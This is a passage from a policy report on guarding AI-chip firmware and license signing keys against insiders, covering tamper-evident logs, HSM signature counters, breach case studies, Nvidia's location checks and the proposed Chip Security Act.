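*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes an influential design that adds a secret key to the chain. The logging machine authenticates each entry with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old one. A separate trusted machine stores the first key and can recalculate the rest. Someone who takes over the logging machine after entry 1,000 can't calculate the earlier keys from the current one, so the trusted machine would detect any change to the first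 1,000 entries.

After the takeover, though, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. This is a serious weakness against insiders, because an administrator may have controlled the machine from the start. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They note that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection can instead send each entry elsewhere immediately. A license server has such a connection, so it could send its entries to a computer run by another department. Firmware needs few signatures, so a printer in a locked room would be enough to record them.

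### Checking a large log

To confirm that one entry is in a hash chain, an auditor may have to download much of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives a figure of 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries, compared with 3 kilobytes for the paper's own design. At 55,600 operating licenses a day, a log would reach that size in about four years.

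It builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single number remains, called the root. With a fourth entry, 21, and the same toy hash:

- Entries 1 and 2 give 10 × 12 + 30 = 150, which leaves 53.
- Entries 3 and 4 give 10 × 45 + 21 = 471, which leaves 83.
- The two results give 10 × 53 + 83 = 613, which leaves 31, the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If an auditor knows the root and asks about entry 3, the server sends the entry (45) along with 21 and 53. The auditor calculates 83 from 45 and 21, then 31 from 53 and 83, and checks that 31 matches the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one number to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs a proof of about 27 numbers.

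A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to the log without altering the earlier ones. Suppose the auditor saved the root, 53, when the log had only two entries. The server now sends 83, which the auditor combines with 53 to get 31 again, the new root, so the first two entries must be the same as before. If an insider had altered one of them, the server would have to find a different number that combines with 53 to give the new root. Anyone could do that with this toy arithmetic, but with a real hash it is infeasible.

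Crosby and Wallach's prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, more than seven times the rate needed to log even 20 million licenses a day. Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle. But the proofs are useful only if someone asks for them, and the design assumes that at least one auditor is honest and that new roots reach the auditors promptly.

### Counting signatures inside the HSM

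If an insider gets the HSM to sign a license without making a log entry, the chain and the tree will still look intact, but the HSM's own count can expose the missing entry. According to Entrust's *Key Use Counting*, Entrust HSMs can increase a counter every time a private key signs, decrypts or helps to agree on a shared secret. If a key only signs, the counter should equal the number of signatures. Microsoft's *CAPolicy.inf Syntax* describes a similar option for certificate authorities that run on Windows, if their HSM supports it.

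Entrust's software counts a key's uses only if the key was created with counting switched on, and each counter belongs to one HSM. Counting doesn't work when several HSMs share the load as a pool. A chipmaker with four HSMs would have to read four counters, and if an insider restored a backup of the key to a fifth HSM, none of those counters would include the signatures made there. Software can also misreport the count. Microsoft's *The certification authority startup event in the Security log* says that two older versions of Windows Server always reported the count as zero at startup.

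A counter does not record what the HSM signed. It also misses administrative acts such as changing a PIN or extracting the key, as a user pointed out in the support forum thread *Nitrokey HSM*. Some HSMs therefore keep their own log. Yubico's *Logging and Logs* describes a small HSM that chains its log entries but has room for only 62. At 55,600 licenses a day, the log would fill up in about a minute and a half and start overwriting the oldest entries, so an insider could erase the record of an improper signature by issuing 62 harmless commands. A setting called Force Audit prevents this by making the HSM refuse further operations until someone has copied the entries out.

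Someone other than the server's administrator should read the HSM's log. Thales' *Audit Logging Overview* describes an HSM with a separate audit role, which even the computer's administrator cannot use without the right password or key.

### The Microsoft key that nobody saw leave

Logs and counters don't record signatures that a thief makes elsewhere with a copy of the key. In May and June 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group had a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens, the signed messages that prove to an online service that a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work for organizations' accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021.

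The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key and lacked the logs to find out. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key during its creation, but found no evidence of a malicious insider. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It never found a crash dump containing the key and did not correct the statement until March 2024.

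The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, because the department's security staff had written an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. It had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway. A chipmaker would get no such warning if a smuggler ran chips on forged licenses.

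The Board recommended checking each token against a database of the tokens the company had issued, as Google does where it can. Microsoft's email service was online and could have done this. A chip in an isolated data center cannot query an outside database, so each license would have to come with proof that it is in the log.

### Witnesses, and chips that require proof

A chip could require an inclusion proof for every license, along with a root signed by several witnesses. A witness is an outside organization that remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof. The chip would then:

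1. Check the issuer's signature on the license.
2. Check that enough witnesses have signed the root.
3. Recalculate the root from the license's hash and the inclusion proof, and refuse the license if the result differs.

Someone with a stolen key would have to put each forged license in the log, where an auditor could find it. The same method works for firmware, but the chipmaker has to build the log check into the unchangeable program that starts the chip, so it may be too late to add it to chips already sold.

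The idea comes from website certificates. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling aim for browsers and other programs to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the public logs. Microsoft has since announced a preview of a service that logs signatures on software and firmware and issues receipts for them. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025) found one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft fixed during the review, and noted that some of the service's assurances depend on hardware, system secrets and users.

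Without witnesses, an insider who ran the log could keep two versions, one with the forged license to pass the chip's check and one without it to show the auditor. *CTng* (Kong, Damon and colleagues, 2026) warns that the certificate logs are still vulnerable to this. The witnesses must also be separate. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw, since fixed, in a program that was supposed to require proof from several logs but could accept proof from a single compromised one.

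A witness cannot determine whether a logged firmware image is legitimate, as transparency.dev explains. Someone who knows what the company meant to sign still has to read the log entries.

### One day's reconciliation

Suppose an issuer with two HSMs compares its records every day. One HSM's signature counter rises from 1,204,300 to 1,232,150 and the other's from 987,600 to 1,015,425, for a total of 55,675 signatures.

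| Record | Total | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures counted by the HSMs | 55,675 | |
| Entries in the signing log | 55,640 | 35 signatures without an entry |
| Entries that match an approval | 55,628 | 12 entries without an approval |

Someone may have deleted the 35 missing entries or sent requests straight to the HSM. A root that the witnesses signed that day can help distinguish the two. If the log can no longer produce a consistency proof from that root, someone has changed the log. If it can, the entries were probably never there. The 12 licenses without an approval could come from an insider or a software fault.

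The issuer has to match individual licenses as well as totals, because an insider could delete one entry and invent another to keep the total the same. Test signatures also need entries. Otherwise the totals would differ slightly every day, and an insider could hide improper signatures in the difference.

Comparing the log with the licenses that chips are using can also reveal misuse. If a license in use is missing from the log, even though the HSM counts have always matched the log, someone has most likely copied the key.

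Investigators did something similar at DigiNotar. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reports that a daily check had caught 128 false certificates, but the one that attackers used against Google's users was not in the company's records. Browsers commonly check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid, so the investigators watched those requests for serial numbers missing from DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar's server had returned "good" for unknown numbers until September 1, 2011, when the company changed the response to "revoked".

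Chips that work offline send no such requests, so inspectors would have to read the licenses on site. If 10,000 of five million chips had forged licenses and inspectors checked 2,000 at random, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can only sample chips they can find, so this comparison is much better at finding forged licenses in known data centers than in a smuggler's.

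Licenses based on a false customer record would also pass all these comparisons, because each would have a log entry and an approval. The issuer still needs inspections for this reason.

### Who should read the log, and how soon?

The late discovery of the Fina certificates showed that someone has to read logs regularly. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies analyze their key-access logs continuously and keep them for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years after it expires. If a chipmaker followed the same rule for a key used for five years, it would keep the logs for at least seven.

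Software can compare the records every hour and send any differences to people outside the signing department, such as internal auditors who report to the board. A regulator could receive the same alerts, so that no manager could suppress them.

Even a daily check may be too slow for licenses. In the earlier example, an insider who controlled the license server could get about 14,400 improper signatures a day, enough for all of a smuggler's 10,000 chips. But customers with 90-day licenses can renew a month early, so the issuer could hold each batch for a few hours without inconveniencing them. To stop an insider from skipping the wait, chips could require a signature on the root from an outside reviewer, who would sign only after the counts agreed. Several reviewers would need to be able to sign, each on their own, so that one computer failure couldn't halt all licensing.

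Firmware releases are rare enough that a person can check every entry in the signing log against the list of planned releases. The chipmaker should do this before it publishes an image, although an insider might already have passed a signed copy to a buyer.

### Keeping customers' information private

The issuer could publish only hashes of its licenses to avoid revealing how many chips each customer runs, much as Sigsum, a public logging system, records signed checksums instead of files. But a license has only a few fields, so a competitor who knew a chip's identity could try likely values until the hash matched. The issuer should therefore add a random number to each license before hashing it, and give that number only to people entitled to check the entry.

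Another option is Schneier and Kelsey's design, which encrypts each entry with a key that depends partly on the entry's type, so an auditor can receive the keys for only some types. A regulator might read every entry and a customer only its own, while the witnesses would see only roots and proofs.

Privacy rules can also slow an investigation. Laws and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the US government about the victims without their consent. The FBI received the list of affected accounts on July 10, more than three weeks after the State Department had reported the break-in. A chipmaker could avoid a similar delay by writing the regulator's access into its customer contracts.

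Firmware creates less conflict because every customer receives the same image. The chipmaker could publish the hash of each image it signs, and outsiders could then ask about any image it had never announced.

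## What do chipmakers disclose, and what do rules require of them?

If a chipmaker published the hash of every firmware image it signed, outsiders could at least see what its signers had done. To judge the risk beforehand, they would need to know how many employees can get firmware signed, whether one of them can do it alone, and who can change those rules. Chipmakers appear to publish much more about how their chips check signatures than about these controls. The June 2026 text of the main chip security bill in Congress would not require chipmakers to disclose these controls to anyone.

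### What Google, Intel and AMD have published

Google has written unusually openly about insider threats, though for phones rather than AI chips. In *Insider Attack Resistance* (2018), Google engineer Shawn Willden pointed out that signing keys have to exist somewhere and that criminals can coerce or trick the people with access to them. Google therefore designed the Pixel 2 phone so that its security module would reject new firmware, even with a valid signature, unless someone entered the user's passcode. This meant that getting an insider to sign malicious firmware was not enough to unlock a stolen phone.

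Using the owner's passcode as the second consent would not work for an AI chip under export restrictions, because the owner may be the smuggler. That consent would have to come from someone else, such as a regulator.

Google also makes AI chips, which it runs mostly in its own data centers. Its white paper on a system called Binary Authorization for Borg describes how those data centers check that software has been reviewed before it runs, so that one employee cannot deploy unreviewed code. The SLSA levels grew out of this system. The paper is a good public account of an insider control, but it covers software that Google runs for itself. A chipmaker that sells its chips has no such control over the buyer's data center.

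Intel has disclosed that a hardware security module (HSM) in a dedicated offline facility generates some of the secret keys that go into its chips for SGX, a processor security feature. That makes theft harder, but a customer would still need to know who can send requests to the HSM. Computer makers also hold some signing keys. In 2023 thieves leaked keys that the computer maker MSI used to sign startup firmware for machines with Intel processors, and Intel replied that computer makers generate those keys.

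AMD published the source code for some of its server processors' security firmware in 2023, which lets outsiders look for backdoors. In 2025, Google researchers revealed a serious mistake in how AMD's processors checked updates to their microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. The check relied on an example key printed in a NIST publication, so the researchers could forge an update without AMD's private key, and two-person control of that key would not have prevented this.

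### Outside reviews and certificates

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, launched a firmware review program called S.A.F.E. with Google and Microsoft in 2023. A chipmaker pays an approved security company to examine a firmware version, and the reviewer publishes a short report with the firmware's hash and any remaining vulnerabilities. A customer can compare that hash with the hash of the installed firmware, a comparison nobody made in the Tipton lottery case. The review covers only code, so it would not show whether a single release manager could later get a different image signed.

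A FIPS 140-3 certificate, the US government's standard certificate for cryptographic equipment, has a similar limit. It shows that a laboratory tested how an HSM protects its keys and identifies its users, but the company that buys the HSM still decides how many people must approve a signature and could give one person every role.

### Nvidia's location checks

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Days later, Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches, but made an exception for optional software that the user controls. Its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, is software of this kind. The tool is free and covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is fewer than the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

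Nvidia has not said when neoclouds outside the United States must start using its location verification tool, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and is creating a team to test the national security risk of its products, services and customers.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a server within 0.8 milliseconds of the request, the chip can be at most 80 kilometers (50 miles) away. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy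 at about 20 miles at best.

Insiders could defeat location checks even though no operating license is involved. If a chip proves its identity with a secret key that firmware can read, a firmware image that an insider corruptly signed could copy the key to a computer in Singapore, which would then answer location checks in place of a chip in China. An employee who runs the location service could more easily record a failed check as passed.

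Nvidia has also reportedly begun asking neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each customer needs before it allocates chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company declined to comment and has not published these requirements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who checks the lists or whether one employee alone can approve them.

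### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it along with two other chip bills. His was the last approval needed, and the combined defense bill was expected within days, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both chambers still had to pass it.

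A detailed version of the text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which a Michigan congressman offered in June for the House defense bill. The final text may differ. This version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data center chips sent abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be:

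- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable organization that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks based on communication delays;
- something else that Commerce considers convincing.

None of the text covers who may sign firmware, how a company must keep its keys, or whether a second person must approve anything. Statements that chips are accounted for are a particular weakness, because the company making one must show that it keeps secure control of the chips but does not need a second employee to confirm the count. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors allege that a false report of this general kind, about a site inspection, helped to release 130 servers.

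The text gives Commerce ways to raise the subject. Commerce's final rule could require companies to report attempts to "spoof, falsify" or "manipulate" a mechanism. Commerce could also keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. An issuer of operating licenses could compare that record with its own customer record.

Within two years, Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them at scale. A serious estimate would include bribery, because considering only technical attacks could make a mechanism look far more secure than it is. In the earlier model, a $1 million bribe for a firmware image that frees 10,000 chips costs $100 per chip, probably much less than physically altering each one.

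If the Act passes in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first final rule would be due in December 2027. Commerce could take until about the end of 2030 to require the stronger mechanisms. The rules would not cover chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive them if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

A Commerce Department interim rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires overseas data centers to get US permission before they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. That is about 760 H100 chips, if the points are the same units as in earlier chip rules. According to Martin, companies also need an export license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Both accounts describe a rule about customers and destinations, not mechanisms in the chips.

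### Objections and replies

The chip industry's first objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia is now requiring its own location software, which makes the objection hard to defend for approximate location checks, though those checks may still be easy to cheat.

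Trade associations also object that many data centers are cut off from outside networks. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in a piece titled *The Chip Security Act* that such sites could use inspections or company statements instead. That solves the network problem but relies more on the honesty of the inspectors and the people who sign the statements.

Nvidia's main security objection is that a kill switch or backdoor would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. CAIS Action Fund replies that location software could not stop a chip from working and that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The first point is sound for software that only reports a location, but the second overstates the Act. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". It does not forbid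 a chipmaker from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

Operating licenses would almost certainly count as such a mechanism, so the Act would not lead to them. Nvidia's objection also applies more strongly to operating licenses than to location checks, because a chip would stop working if its license expired. The objection applies partly to current firmware signing. A corrupt employee could sign an update that disables chips, although owners could refuse to install it.

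### Standards that a chipmaker could adopt

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalog of security controls that includes separation of duties and two-person approval. Control AC-5 requires an organization to identify which duties need separating and to set people's access accordingly. For example, the people who manage access should not also manage the audit records. AC-3(2), an optional addition to control AC-3, requires two authorized people to approve whichever actions the organization chooses. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Similar options cover system changes, the deletion of audit records and the destruction of backups.

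NIST also publishes standard selections of these controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate and high selections include separation of duties, but none of the three includes the two-person options. An organization could therefore meet every control in the high selection while letting one person order a signature, provided that person did not also hold a conflicting role.

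*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels for the files that contain a trained AI model. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop increasingly determined government operations. The recommendations include setting up an insider threat program and giving fewer people access to the model.

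The comparison between AI models and signing keys holds well for theft, since both are secret files that a thief could copy. It is weaker for misuse, because an employee can misuse a signing key with only one approved request and a short signature, whereas stealing a model requires getting a very large file out of the building.

RAND's levels also assume different attacker budgets, about $1 million at level 3 and up to $1 billion at level 5. A smuggler who could gain $361 million from one firmware image might easily spend more than $1 million, so a chipmaker using the scale would need to aim above the first level that mentions insiders.

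| Rule or standard | What it covers | Is it binding on a chipmaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing export controls | Illegal exports, and knowingly helping with them | Yes |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Checking whether exported chips have been diverted | Not yet law; would apply to companies that design the chips, but not to those that only manufacture them |
| SP 800-53 | Separation of duties; optional two-person approval | Only where a contract requires it, such as for a cloud service sold to federal agencies |
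| FIPS 140-3 | The HSM's own protections | No, although federal agencies generally have to use certified equipment |
| S.A.F.E. | Outside review of firmware | No, unless a customer insists |
| RAND's security levels | Protection of AI models against theft | No |

Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53 for their own systems. If a federal regulator issued operating licenses, these controls would apply to its license server, but a chipmaker doing the same work would not have to follow them. The two-person option is not mandatory, so even the regulator would have to choose it.

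Large customers might achieve more than voluntary standards. A cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips could insist on an outside review of the signing system, as browser makers did with Symantec. But such a customer would mainly care about sabotage and would have less reason to worry about an employee who unlocks a smuggler's chips.

### What the licensing proposals ask for

People who propose operating licenses generally agree that no single party should control the keys. Petrie's 2025 off-switch design covers key custody in two rows of a table. In one row, Petrie calls for a quorum of independent parties but doesn't specify how many parties the quorum needs, who employs them, or what they should check before approving. Petrie suggests only that a national regulator or the members of an international agreement might decide who may use a chip.

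The circuitry gets far more attention. Petrie wants it to withstand a secret project with $1 billion to spend on unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could offer each member of a five-person quorum $100 million and still have half its budget left. Because the physical design makes attacking the chips so expensive, bribing the people who hold the keys may be cheaper.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose attaching a processor to an AI chip to check whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. The processor would accept new rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approved them, and different kinds of update could need different approvers. They also want the system to be free of deliberate flaws that insiders could use to get around the rules, and open to checks by third parties.

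Under this design, an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. If three of five stakeholders must approve each update, a false display could trick three of them, as one did at Bybit, into approving an update that lowers the threshold to one. A single corrupt stakeholder could then approve anything. Changing the approval rule should therefore require more approvals than an ordinary update, and a waiting period long enough for the other two stakeholders to object.
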